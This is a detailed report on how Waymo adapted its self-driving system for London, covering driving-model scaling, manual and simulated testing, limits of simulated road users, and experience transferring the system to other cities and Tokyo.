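With 10 times as much computation, the best driving model is about 4.3 times as large and needs about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same amount of computation, it is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. This is convenient for a system that has to run in a car, but means that driving models need a lot of data for their size.

The researchers measured errors with a quantity called loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to what road users really did. The lowest loss at each budget closely followed

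*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *k*

where *a*, *b* and *k* are constants estimated from the results, and *b* is negative. The first term shrinks as computation increases, but *k* remains. It may partly reflect how unpredictable people are. The researchers mainly suspected limits of the study, including the amount of data, overlap between examples and the simple inputs.

They also tested whether better predictions led to better driving. After a little fine-tuning to follow a route, the models drove in closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car's actions change what happens next. A 30-second run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The models failed less often as training computation increased, but the researchers cautioned that the range of computation they tested was too narrow to establish a precise law.

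This is good evidence that more training improves prediction and simulated driving, but it does not show that the improvement transfers to a new country. The researchers named only San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles as examples of where the data came from, and reported no test on a city or country left out of training. The definition of failure also depends on location, because it compares the car with a human driver on the same road, so a car that matched American drivers perfectly could still be too hesitant or too assertive for London.

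More data from the same places can make some errors worse. If a model has learned that oncoming cars pass on its left, another million American miles may only make it more confident of this. A better test would train models on increasing amounts of American data and measure each one's errors on London recordings. If the errors in London fell as quickly as those in America, that would be strong evidence of transfer. If they levelled off early, Waymo would need London data to make further progress. Waymo has the recordings to run this test but has not published one.

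Another experiment in the study is more encouraging for London. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the movements of Waymo's own car. About 10 miles of observed driving were worth two or three miles of driving by a specialist. The researchers suggested that learning from other drivers might help models work in new areas, although Waymo's cars collected all the observations.

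If this holds in London, each recorded mile gives Waymo more to learn from than its own car's driving, because the car also records the drivers around it. Those drivers may show local custom better than Waymo's specialists, who are driving left-hand-drive cars.

### A pedestrian at a zebra crossing

Suppose a Waymo car is driving at 20 mph along a London street, 30 metres from a zebra crossing. A delivery van is parked illegally on the zigzag lines to the left, just before the crossing. Beyond the van, and partly hidden by it, a woman has stopped at the kerb. Waymo has not published how its system handles this situation, so the details here are inferred from its general design.

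At 20 mph, the car covers about nine metres a second. If it brakes gently, at two metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop. It therefore has a little over a second before it must start slowing or risk having to brake harder later.

The cameras pick up the stripes and the visible part of the woman. Lidar helps separate her from the van because she is further away. Radar adds little while she stands still. All of this should work as it does in America, though the perception system needs to distinguish the flashing amber beacon from a traffic light. None of the sensors can detect a second person who is completely hidden behind the van, and more data from London would not change that.

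The new map supplies the speed limit and the positions of the crossing and the zigzag lines, but not the van. The software has to work out whether the van has parked or stopped to let someone cross, because overtaking a vehicle that has stopped to give way at a zebra crossing is illegal. The zigzag lines suggest nobody should be parking there, but delivery drivers don't always obey them. Hazard lights and an empty driver's seat would be better clues.

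The prediction step then estimates whether the woman will cross. Experience with people at unsignalled crossings in America should help, as should knowing which way she is facing. But people in London may expect drivers to stop at a zebra crossing and step out sooner than the software predicts. To use invented numbers, a model trained in America might give her a 20% chance of stepping out when 60% of Londoners in her position would. Recordings from London could correct that estimate, and engineers could also vary the scene in simulation.

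This error might not be dangerous. Slowing down delays the car by a few seconds, but hitting someone could kill them, so a well-designed system would slow down even for a 20% chance that the pedestrian will cross. A rule to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing would also apply whatever the exact probability. The validation layer should block any path that would take the car over the crossing once she has stepped onto it.

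The opposite error, waiting for the woman when she is only reading a message, is more likely to cause trouble because the car will hold up the traffic behind it. A human driver might notice that she hasn't looked up and move off slowly. The software could do the same if its embeddings carry enough information about her posture, but how long it should wait depends partly on local custom. A remote assistant would answer too late to help the car decide whether to brake, but once the car had stopped, the assistant could help it work out whether the van was going to move.

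## What did Waymo do on real roads to prepare the system for London?

Waymo announced its London plans on 15 October 2025, before its test cars had arrived. Its spokesperson Ethan Teicher said in City AM's *I tried a self-driving taxi ahead of Waymo's UK debut* that the cars would come "in the coming weeks", starting with a small fleet. Waymo then tested the system on a closed course and paid local drivers to drive manually across the city. About six months after the announcement, the software was driving on public roads.

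Waymo already had engineers in London and Oxford, some of whom worked on closed-loop simulation. It chose Moove, which already worked with it in Phoenix and Miami, to run the fleet and handle jobs such as charging and cleaning, according to Mathews (2025), in *Waymo says it will expand to Europe next year with London launch*.

### From the first cars to software control

Early December is the best estimate for when Waymo began driving on London's public roads, though the company has not published the date of the first drive. On 8 December, it posted that its vehicles "are now driving in London", with a picture of one on the Abbey Road zebra crossing. In another announcement, quoted in RAC's *Waymo's self-driving cars now driving in London*, the company wrote that the Waymo Driver had "landed". Leggett (2026), in *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*, reported that manual driving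 began in December. Sky News and Koopman both dated it to "last autumn", which can also be right because autumn lasts until about 21 December by the astronomical calendar. Some cars may also have arrived in November and gone to the closed course first.

People drove the cars at first. Waymo told The National in March that trained specialists were "operating the vehicles", and Sky News reported in mid-April that the software had taken over within the past few weeks. The switch therefore probably came in late March or early April, after about four months of manual driving. Some early coverage implied that the cars were already driving themselves. LBC called them "unmanned" in December, and Putney News' *Spotted a driverless car in Putney?* (2026) described them in January as "driving themselves".

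The table shows how the fleet grew. The January count comes from Coast FM and the April count from TechCrunch's *London gets closer to its first robotaxi service as Waymo begins testing* (2026).

| Date | Who drove | Cars in London | Area | London miles so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Nobody yet | None | Not announced | None |
| 8 December 2025 | Specialists | Number not published | 19 boroughs and the City of London | Not published |
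| 29 January 2026 | Specialists | About 24 | 19 boroughs | Not published |
| 14 April 2026 | Software, with a specialist at the wheel | About 100 | 100 square miles | "Tens of thousands", driven manually |

These figures imply that each car did not drive far each day. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 miles, and the fleet averaged 24 cars over the 15 or so weeks before the software took over, each car would have covered about 20 miles a day. Waymo says its testing typically runs 24 hours a day, so it presumably spread a few hours of driving per car across the day and night.

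Waymo itself seems to have decided when its software was ready to start driving autonomously. *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026), a research paper for the London Assembly, summarizes the British code of practice for trials, which requires a company to have a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. None of these requirements measures how well the software drives, so the start of autonomous driving did not mean that officials had judged the software ready.

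### What each kind of driving produced

On a closed course, engineers can repeat a dangerous event as often as they like, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a van. Nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. Engineers can also check that the sensors and brakes still work after the cars have crossed the Atlantic. Waymo has not disclosed where its course was or what it tested there. Staged tests reveal little about how local people behave on the road, because the people in them follow a script.

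Manual driving on public roads has several uses, including building the detailed map, and a single trip can serve all of them. For mapping, covering every street matters more than driving a long distance, though repeat visits help because a parked lorry can hide a kerb or a road marking. Waymo said it aimed to gather data from the widest possible range of street layouts. Panigrahi, its chief product officer, told Koopman that the cars whose reversing annoyed Shoreditch residents had been collecting data, and that they were avoiding the street now that Waymo had enough.

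The same trips also record local behaviour. In its April statement, Waymo called the early mileage "a baseline of context" for the system. The phrase is vague, but probably means the recordings gave the simulation of London realistic streets and traffic to start from.

Waymo also uses new data to check the software. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the method Waymo applies in every new city. Engineers compare the system's driving with a "proven baseline", look for local characteristics that explain any differences, and refine the AI "as needed". To take an invented example, suppose the software brakes hard twice as often in London as in San Francisco, often near zebra crossings. Engineers might find that it is mistaking Belisha beacons for amber traffic lights. They could then add the beacons to the map, train the perception system on more pictures of them, or both.

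The phrase "as needed" allows for a new city that needs almost no changes. Waymo wrote that local nuances were "becoming fewer with every city", but this is weak evidence about London, its first British city, because Waymo was announcing driverless operations in Miami, Orlando and three cities in Texas, where traffic keeps to the right and most road rules are familiar.

Once the software is driving, specialists can report faults that the car's measurements might miss. Waymo says that on its test trips to other regions, specialists comment on how the driving feels and point out anything unusual about the area. For example, a Londoner at the wheel might notice that the car waited at a gap where local drivers would have gone. The car would not flag this as a fault, and a specialist who had learned to drive in Phoenix might think the car had done well.

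### Why a small local sample can be enough

In April, Waymo's total of 170 million rider-only miles in the United States was growing by more than 4 million a week. At that rate, the American fleet covered 100,000 miles, the upper limit of the "tens of thousands" driven manually in London, in a little over four hours. The American miles are evidence of how the software performs when it drives alone, while the London miles provide information about the city.

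Waymo (2022) expected to need relatively little local data in a new place. It had tested the system across 13 US states so that the software would learn skills that apply anywhere, such as getting through roadworks. Its engineers could then concentrate on local differences, such as the climate or particular road rules. By this reasoning, the London data has to cover only the differences between London and the places where the system has already driven.

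How many miles Waymo needs to drive depends on how common each difference between London and US roads is. Mapping takes the fewest. Greater London has roughly 9,000 miles of road, so the 100 square miles where Waymo is testing might contain about 2,000, allowing for denser streets near the centre. A fleet that drove 50,000 miles could have covered each mile of road about 25 times.

Common behaviour also needs only a modest sample. Suppose engineers want to know how often London drivers give way at a narrow gap. If the true proportion is *p* and they have *n* independent examples, the 95% margin of error is about

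±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 400 examples and a true proportion of one half, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Cars might record 400 narrow gaps in a few hundred miles of side streets. Engineers would need more examples than that because drivers may behave differently at night or in another borough, but tens of thousands of miles should still be plenty.

Rare events are a different matter. If something happens on average once every *m* miles, the chance of driving *N* miles without encountering it is about

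*e*^(−*N*/*m*)

An event that happens once every 1,000 miles would turn up about 50 times in 50,000 miles. For an event that happens once every 100,000 miles, there is a 61% chance that the recordings contain no example, and for one that happens once every million miles, the chance is 95%.

Waymo's experience in American cities can fill some of this gap. A child chasing a ball into the road is rare in any city, and the right response is the same everywhere. The small London sample is weakest for events that are both rare and local, such as a police officer sending traffic the wrong way around a roundabout after a crash. Waymo's American cars have seldom encountered anything similar, and its London cars may not have either.

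Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, made a similar point to The National. He said current models could resolve 95% of the problems fairly quickly, but a company could not release a system until it had resolved 99.9%. These are round numbers, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, the quick start in London is a poor guide to how long the rest of the work will take.

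### Sirens, police and passengers

Emergency vehicles require software changes and a good deal of work with people. British sirens differ from American ones, as Panigrahi mentioned, and so do the lights. British police cars, ambulances and fire engines all use blue lights, while many American fire engines and ambulances use red. The perception system has to learn which lights and sounds mean that the car should make way. It can probably learn this from fairly few recordings, because the lights and sirens don't vary much within London.

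Police officers' instructions are harder, since an officer can overrule the map, the signals and the usual rules. Steve McNamara, who leads the Licensed Taxi Drivers Association, asked how a Waymo car would cope when navigation apps showed a road as open but a police officer was turning traffic back. *London's iconic black cabs face robot competition as Waymo begins trialling robotaxis* (De Kerchove, 2026) quotes him calling the idea "crazy." McNamara represents drivers who would compete with Waymo, but his question is fair. Waymo trains its cars to recognize police officers and hand gestures, according to Koopman, and the cars can contact remote staff about unusual cases.

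London's police might want more than that assurance because of incidents in America. LBC reported that in early December 2025, just before the London driving became public, a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove into an armed police stand-off while a suspect lay face down on the road. In other American cases, Waymo's cars have become stuck and blocked emergency vehicles. Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, visited Waymo in San Francisco in March 2026. The National reported that he wanted to discuss how the cars would follow London's traffic laws, and to be reassured that they would get out of the way in an emergency.

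By the time Koopman interviewed Panigrahi, Waymo had spent "multiple months" working with London's emergency services. Its usual programme includes a free online course and hands-on sessions with local police, fire and ambulance crews before a service opens to the public, according to IoT M2M Council's *Waymo helps first responders deal with self-driving cars*. Crews learn how to approach and handle a driverless car, with or without passengers. This training could prevent some problems that better software would not, such as firefighters not knowing how to get a car moved when it has stopped across their station's exit.

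Waymo is also collecting data that has more to do with running a taxi service than with driving safely. The cars record how long they take to travel along each road, and Waymo uses this to model how much traffic the road can carry, which can help it estimate arrival times and choose routes. Panigrahi also described a pub where people's preferred drop-off point varies with the time of day. Some want to get out right in front, while others prefer to get out a block away because the area is crowded. Waymo had no paying passengers in London to learn this from, and Koopman did not report how the company had learned it.

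### Why the steering wheels are on the left

The London I-Paces are left-hand drive because they came from Waymo's American fleet. The steering wheel's position does not matter when the car drives itself, but specialists use the wheel during testing, so Waymo trains them to handle a left-hand-drive car on British roads.

Because Waymo reused the fifth-generation equipment, engineers can largely rule out a change of sensors as the cause if the cars drive worse in London than in America. But a specialist in the left-hand seat who can't see past a parked van may hang back where a driver in a British car would pull out, which would make London driving look slightly more hesitant in the recordings than it is. The blocked view might also lead the specialist to take over from the software sooner than necessary.

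Waymo may not keep the advantage of familiar equipment. It has been fitting its sixth-generation system to other vehicles, including the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which it began testing with specialists on board. If it later brings that system to London, it can reuse the maps and much of what it has learned about local behaviour, but it will still have to check how the new combination of sensors and software performs on the same streets.

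### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo has not published its total mileage in London. "Tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 miles or 90,000, and it covers only manual driving up to April. Its London web page cites more than 200 million miles on public roads overall but no figure for London.

Waymo has also not disclosed how many hours of London driving it used for training. Hours would be more informative than miles, because a car in slow traffic can record many encounters without going far. At an average of 10 mph, 50,000 miles would take 5,000 hours, about 1% of the 447,000 hours that Baniodeh and colleagues used in their study of scaling. Waymo may not have trained on all of its London driving, since engineers normally keep some recordings out of training to test the model.

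The biggest unknown is how much Waymo changed the driving model. Its engineers might have left the model almost unchanged and given it a British map and British rules, fine-tuned it on London recordings, or retrained it on data from every city, including London. Dolgov's claim that the AI was "generalizing very well" would be most impressive in the first case. The mileage is not enough to tell which of these happened, because engineers can retrain an entire model on a small set of recordings, or collect a large set and use it only to confirm that the old model works.

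## How was simulation used, and what can it not supply?

Waymo said in April that manual driving in London allowed its engineers to train the software in a simulated version of the city. It did not say whether the simulation covers the whole test area or a collection of recorded scenes, or how closely the simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave like Londoners. But the company has described how its simulations work in general. Simulation may partly explain why so few miles in London were enough for the software to take over the driving.

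### From a recorded drive to a simulated one

Suppose a specialist drives down a street in Hackney with cars parked on both sides, meets an oncoming van and pulls into a gap to let it through. To turn the car's recording into a simulation, engineers first rebuild the scene, using Waymo's foundation model to reduce the sensor readings to a compact description of the road, the traffic lights and each road user. Other models can then generate camera and lidar data from that description, so the driving software receives roughly what its sensors would have picked up on the street.

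Next, in closed-loop simulation, the software drives in the specialist's place. It might creep forward where the specialist pulled in. The van's recorded movements would then no longer make sense, so a model of road users has to estimate what the van driver would do instead. The software and the simulated van driver keep responding to each other until one of them gets through.

Engineers can also change the scene, for example by making the van arrive a second earlier, narrowing the gap by 20 centimetres or adding rain. Waymo uses text prompts to change the weather and time of day, and separate controls for road users and traffic lights. Engineers can also vary a simulated driver's temperament. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes simulated road users with adjustable settings for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration.

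The last step is to score the result with a Waymo model called the Critic, which checks for unsafe driving, breaches of traffic law, poor progress and uncomfortable braking. The score has to include progress because a car that lost points only for collisions could get a perfect score by never moving.

A simpler method is to replay the recording, with everyone else moving exactly as they did on the day. Waymo compared this to "stepping into a video replay", in which the traffic doesn't react to what you do. Replay works badly once the software drives differently from the specialist, because the recorded van may drive straight into the car.

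*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a self-driving car departs from its recorded path while other road users replay their recorded movements. The researchers changed the car's speed, position on the road or direction in 2,636 recorded scenes. In 83% of them, at least one other road user collided with the car. The researchers had picked paths that would force others to react, so the figure would be lower for small departures. But a narrow London street also forces other road users to react to the car.

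### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, while specialists were still driving the London cars, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated driving scenes. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3, trained on a very large and varied set of videos, creates realistic three-dimensional environments that a user can move through. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the form that Waymo's sensors would record.

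The videos matter because a simulator trained only on a company's own recordings has little information about anything its cars have not encountered. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the new model lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, and the scene changes accordingly. They can alter the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe what they want in words, such as fog at dawn or an entirely invented scene.

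Two of the World Model's abilities would be more useful in London than generating the spectacular scenes Waymo showed, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road, and furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac. The first is rerunning a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down if the new route strays too far from the original, but the World Model can generate the views that no camera captured.

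The second is to convert ordinary dashcam or phone videos into simulations with both camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples came from Norway, Utah and Death Valley. In principle, it could do the same with videos that London drivers have recorded.

Waymo also gave "negotiating passage in a narrow lane" as an example of a scene that is hard to simulate, because it takes a long time to play out and simulation quality is harder to maintain over longer runs. A more efficient version of the model can run for longer. Waymo demonstrated it on a busy neighbourhood, a steep street with motorcyclists, a freeway and a U-turn, but did not list a narrow-lane meeting.

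Waymo has not publicly connected the World Model to its work in London. The February announcement does not mention the city, and the April statement about a simulated London does not name the model. A connection is plausible, since Waymo said the model would help it expand to "more places", but Waymo could equally have built the simulated London with older tools. The February announcement also gave selected examples but no measurements of the scenes' accuracy.

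*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to simulate a city, using a model developed largely at Waymo that takes a map and generates traffic for a whole trip. As the car moves, the model adds and removes road users and changes the traffic lights, but it represents everything as positions and sizes, without images. It learned from nine-second clips, yet can simulate trips of several minutes.

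This approach would suit a new city, because engineers could load a map of London before they had many recordings from there. But a model trained only on American recordings would simulate drivers on British streets who behave like Americans, and engineers would need London recordings to correct that.

### How realistic are simulated road users?

Waymo runs a public competition, the Sim Agents Challenge, for models of road users. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) describe the 2025 rules in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. A model receives about one second of a recorded scene and its map, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score reflects how likely the real events were, given those versions. Collisions and leaving the road each count for 25%, distance to the nearest road user and time to collision for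 10% each, and six other measures, including speed, acceleration and running red lights, for 5% each.

The best model in Pei and colleagues' comparison had a realism score of 0.7858, and the lowest of the eight they listed scored 0.7814. These scores are not the percentage of behaviour that is realistic. The top model scored 0.92 for keeping to the road layout and rules, 0.81 for interactions and only 0.49 for the way road users speed up, slow down and turn. Speed may be harder to predict than whether someone stays on the road, but London drivers use small changes in speed to show each other who is going first.

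The competition also leaves out the most important part of testing a driving system, which is having the software being tested control the car. One model controls all the road users, including the self-driving car, so it can coordinate them to avoid each other. In a real test, the simulated road users have to react to whatever the software does.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two situations using TrajTok, which scored 0.7852 in the competition. When TrajTok controlled everybody, an average of 0.0099 road users per scene caused a collision with the self-driving car. When the car followed its own path, the average was 0.1407, about 14 times as high, partly because the researchers chose difficult paths. Replay was still much worse, with 0.98 such collisions per scene. The researchers also found that a model could improve on realism without getting better at reacting, probably because recordings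 contain few examples of people responding to a car that behaves unexpectedly.

A simulated driver may avoid a collision in an unrealistic way. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, tested several simulators on 288 difficult six-second scenes in which the driving software saw only generated camera images. They compared the simulated drivers' reactions with those of the same vehicles in the recordings. In World Engine, the best existing system they tested, the timing of reactions was nearly right, with an overlap of 0.95 between the simulated and real distributions, where 1 is a perfect match. The strength of reactions was much less realistic, with an overlap of 0.58. Simulated drivers typically braked or accelerated at up to 4.7 metres per second squared, compared with 2.3 for real drivers.

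This kind of error could teach the software to drive too assertively. If simulated van drivers brake hard whenever the Waymo car edges forward, the software learns that edging forward works, even though a real van driver might not brake.

Hu and colleagues' own simulator raised the overlap for strength to 0.87. They also gave simulated cars working brake lights and indicators, which changed the driving software's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of the scenes. They did not simulate flashing headlights, which London drivers often use to let someone through. A simulator without them would leave out some of the communication between drivers on narrow streets.

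Recordings can't show how people would have reacted to a different action, so *ReactDrive* (2026) tested simulated reactions by having people compare pairs of generated scenes. In 623 comparisons with five other models, people preferred the reactions in ReactDrive's scenes 96% of the time. This is a reasonable test of whether a reaction looks plausible, but someone who has never driven in London might not notice that a simulated Londoner waits too long.

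Engineers also can't judge a simulator by how good it looks. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested two world models for driving and found that the one with better images was worse at following the driving actions it received. If the software brakes and the simulated car doesn't slow down properly, the test result means little.

Simulations also drift away from reality as they run. Tan and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, *p* and *q*, with their average, *m*:

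JS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

This measure is 0 if simulated and recorded traffic have the same distribution, and grows as they differ. For the number of road users around the car, it was 0.25 in 30-second runs and 0.40 in five-minute runs. Small errors build up because each step starts from the last one. This is a bigger problem for simulating a long stand-off between two drivers than for simulating a pedestrian stepping into the road.

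### Fifty encounters and 50,000 tests

Simulation can turn a few recordings into many tests, but variants of a recording are less useful than new observations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's cars recorded 50,000 miles in London and met an oncoming vehicle 50 times on narrow streets where neither driver had an obvious place to pull in. If engineers made 1,000 variants of each meeting, they could test the software 50,000 times.

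The variants would add a lot to the recordings, each of which shows what happened after only one decision. They would let the software try other decisions and learn which ones tend to work. They would also show engineers where good driving starts to fail, which is hard to learn from 50 meetings that all ended safely. For example, a car that copes with a gap of 2.6 metres may scrape a mirror at 2.4, and one that waits sensibly for a slow van may misjudge a fast one.

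But 1,000 variants of one meeting have much in common, including the street, the parked cars and the starting positions. If the software handles one badly, it will probably handle many of the others badly too. For estimating how often the software fails in such meetings, the number of independent tests they are worth is roughly

50,000 / (1 + 999*ρ*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same meeting. The variants are equivalent to 50,000 independent tests if *ρ* is 0, but only 50 if it is 1. At a modest correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 500, and making a million variants of each meeting would barely raise that number.

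The formula also assumes that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Now suppose that 2% of London drivers in these meetings do something the software doesn't expect, such as pulling into a gap on the wrong side of the road and waiting for the other car to go round them. The chance that none of the 50 recorded drivers does this is

(1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So there is more than a one-in-three chance that the habit is missing from the recordings, and making variants doesn't change that. Engineers can vary the van's speed, the width of the gap and the weather, but the simulated van driver's behaviour still comes from what the model has learned. The model might produce the habit by accident, or because Genie 3 learned it from a video. But without a recording or some local knowledge, engineers couldn't tell a real London habit from a simulator error.

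A specialist who knows London could describe the habit, and engineers could then add it to the simulation. Dashcam videos could also help, but people tend to keep and share the unusual ones, so the videos would be a poor guide to how often something happens. In both cases, the new information comes from observing London traffic.

The 50 awkward meetings are not the only evidence of how drivers give way. Drivers also give way in ordinary narrow gaps, which are much more common, and much of what they do there should carry over to awkward meetings. The habits most likely to be missing from the evidence are those that appear only in unusual situations.

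### Why use simulation, and how far to trust it

The best argument for simulation is that some situations are too rare or too dangerous to test on a road. Engineers should not put a real child at risk to find out whether a software update has made the car brake later. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show statistically that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of humans. Engineers may also need new evidence whenever they change the software.

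Simulation also lets engineers repeat a test. They can have the same child step out from behind the same van for every new version of the software. If a new version stops the car half a metre sooner, they can be fairly confident that the software made the difference. On a real street, the child, the van and the weather would differ each time.

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways simulation results can mislead engineers. If simulated traffic is more forgiving than real traffic, the results give them false confidence. If the simulator produces failures that wouldn't happen on a road, they waste time fixing false alarms. In London, simulated drivers who always give way could make the software too assertive, while simulated drivers who never give way could make it too timid. Too much assertiveness is more dangerous, but an overly timid car could block a street.

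Another risk is that Waymo's models for driving, simulating and judging can share the same mistakes, because they all come from one foundation model. If that model underestimates how readily Londoners step onto a zebra crossing, simulated pedestrians will wait too often, the driving software will learn to expect that, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo presents the shared origin as a strength, and improving the foundation model can benefit all three.

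Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three models has a 10% chance of getting a particular local habit wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all inherit the error from the foundation model.

Waymo checks its driving system with a Critic, and wrote that without a good one the system risks "grading its own homework". The Critic reviews both real and simulated driving and flags events that the car could have handled better. Waymo then generates better responses to those events, trains the software on them, tests it in simulation and has the Critic check the fix. The new software goes onto the road only after passing a separate safety review, which includes human experts. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan et al.) also prevented the driving model and the traffic model from seeing each other's plans, so that they could not coordinate as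 they can in the Sim Agents Challenge.

Real driving is the most independent of these checks, because a model's predictions don't affect how a pedestrian in Hackney behaves. Engineers could hold back some London recordings and test whether simulated traffic matches them. Since April, they could also have used simulation to predict where specialists would need to take over, then compared the predictions with what happened on the road. Correctly predicting most of the takeovers would be good evidence that the simulated London resembles the real one. Waymo has not published such a comparison.

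Published research does not fill the gap either. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed reported more than one type of measurement, such as how realistic the sensor data was and how the car then drove. Without both, it is hard to tell which simulator flaws lead to wrong conclusions about safety.

Waymo argues that neither simulation nor driving with a specialist on board can replace rider-only driving, which exposes situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". This argument favours Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million rider-only miles in America, but it also applies to London, where Waymo had reported none.

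## What happened when Waymo moved its system to other cities?

By early December 2026, Waymo had no rider-only record in London, but it had one in many American cities. It was serving 10 American cities at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), and 15 by mid-September. Waymo took about six and a half years, from December 2018 to June 2025, to open its first five. The faster pace suggests that much of the system's driving ability transfers between cities. But several faults appeared only after the cars had been driving without a human driver for months.

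### Are new cities taking less time?

The table gives approximate dates for six cities. The preparation dates are the least exact because Waymo or its predecessor at Google had already driven in most of these cities before preparing a service there.

| City | Preparation began | First rider-only driving | First public riders with no specialist on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Spring 2016 | October 2017 | Late 2019 |
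| San Francisco | Early 2021 | March 2022 | November 2022 |
| Los Angeles | Autumn 2022 | Early 2023 | March 2024 |
| Austin | Spring 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| Miami | Early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| San Antonio | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 |

The time from preparation to public rides fell from more than three years in Phoenix to less than one in San Antonio, though Austin took longer than Los Angeles. The wait for public rides after the cars could drive alone shortened the most, from about two years in Phoenix to about two months in Miami.

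Better transfer is only one possible reason. In Phoenix, Waymo was still developing the system, using minivans with older equipment, so the interval there includes years of basic engineering. Permits also affected the timing in California, which requires separate approvals from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission. The commission did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Texas and Florida had no comparable step when Waymo opened there.

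In Austin, Waymo's cars drove without specialists on board for about a year before the public could ride in them, through Uber's app. That wait probably had more to do with commercial choices than with the software. The supply of cars also limits how many cities Waymo can open at once. Its recalls, which give a rough idea of fleet size, covered about 3,100 driverless vehicles in November 2025 and about 4,500 a year later.

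Waymo can also limit its service when it opens in a city, and it can open sooner if it leaves out the harder roads. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo admitted riders gradually before opening the service to everyone on 14 October 2026. In Las Vegas, the service area was 24 square miles, about a quarter of the area where Waymo was testing in London. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that only five of the 15 metropolitan areas had freeway rides by November.

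The time from preparation to rider-only driving is therefore the better measure of how well the system transfers, because it depends less on partners and ticketing. It fell from about 18 months in Phoenix to a year in Austin and less than a year in Miami. About a year after manual driving began in London, Waymo had not yet reached rider-only driving there, though British permits and Waymo's caution could explain some of the difference.

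These dates are also weak evidence of how well the cars drove. Waymo's comparison with human drivers pools data from five metropolitan areas, so it doesn't show whether the system was as safe in its first months in Austin as it was in Phoenix.

### Tokyo, the first city with traffic on the left

Waymo began testing in Tokyo about eight months before London. It announced the project in December 2024. Gopal (2024), in *Waymo autonomous vehicles to debut in Tokyo with Nihon Kotsu and GO*, described it as a "road trip" on which the cars would adapt to left-hand traffic. Nihon Kotsu, Tokyo's largest taxi company, looks after the cars, and GO provides a taxi app. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reported that Waymo had trained both companies to manage the fleet and had set up training for emergency crews.

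Nihon Kotsu's drivers started driving the cars manually in April 2025, on everything from wide main roads to narrow local streets. The trials cover seven of Tokyo's 23 wards, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. By the end of March 2026, the software was driving, with a Nihon Kotsu employee behind the wheel. Waymo has not published the date of the switch, so the manual stage could have lasted almost a year or much less. The manual stage in London lasted about four months.

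In September 2026 the three companies agreed to prepare a driverless service for 2027. In *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, Waymo says the date depends on permits and on completing its checks of the system, and it expects the fleet to grow to about 100 vehicles. Employees were still at the wheel then. In October, News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* reported that Toyota and Waymo also planned to run driverless taxis in 2027 but had not decided where.

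Waymo has said little about what it learned in Tokyo. It wrote that the cars were "confidently navigating narrow neighborhood roads" and driving safely through dense crowds, but gave no mileage, takeover rate or list of software changes. Ichiro Kawanabe, GO's chairman, said the manual driving was meant to provide the data needed to adapt the system to Tokyo. Nicole Gavel, who leads Waymo's partnerships, described "teaching" the technology the nuances of the city's streets. Both descriptions fit adaptation with local data better than zero-shot transfer.

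Waymo's earlier driving in Tokyo complicates Dolgov's claim about London. Waymo pools its fleet's data, so recordings from Tokyo may have entered the training before any car reached London. If so, they would have given the model many examples of oncoming cars passing on its right, which American data lacks, and some of what looked like generalization from American roads would have come from a year of driving on the left in Japan.

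That would still be useful transfer, but between more similar places. Driving in Tokyo could not have prepared the system for everything in Britain, since roundabouts are rare in Japan and Japanese traffic lights go straight from red to green. Waymo has not disclosed whether the Japanese data improved its driving in London.

### Five recalls in a year

Waymo's most detailed public descriptions of its software faults are in the recall reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the vehicles and can remotely change their software or the conditions in which they operate, so these recalls rarely involve taking cars to a garage.

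The table shows five recalls that concern how the cars respond to unusual situations on the road.

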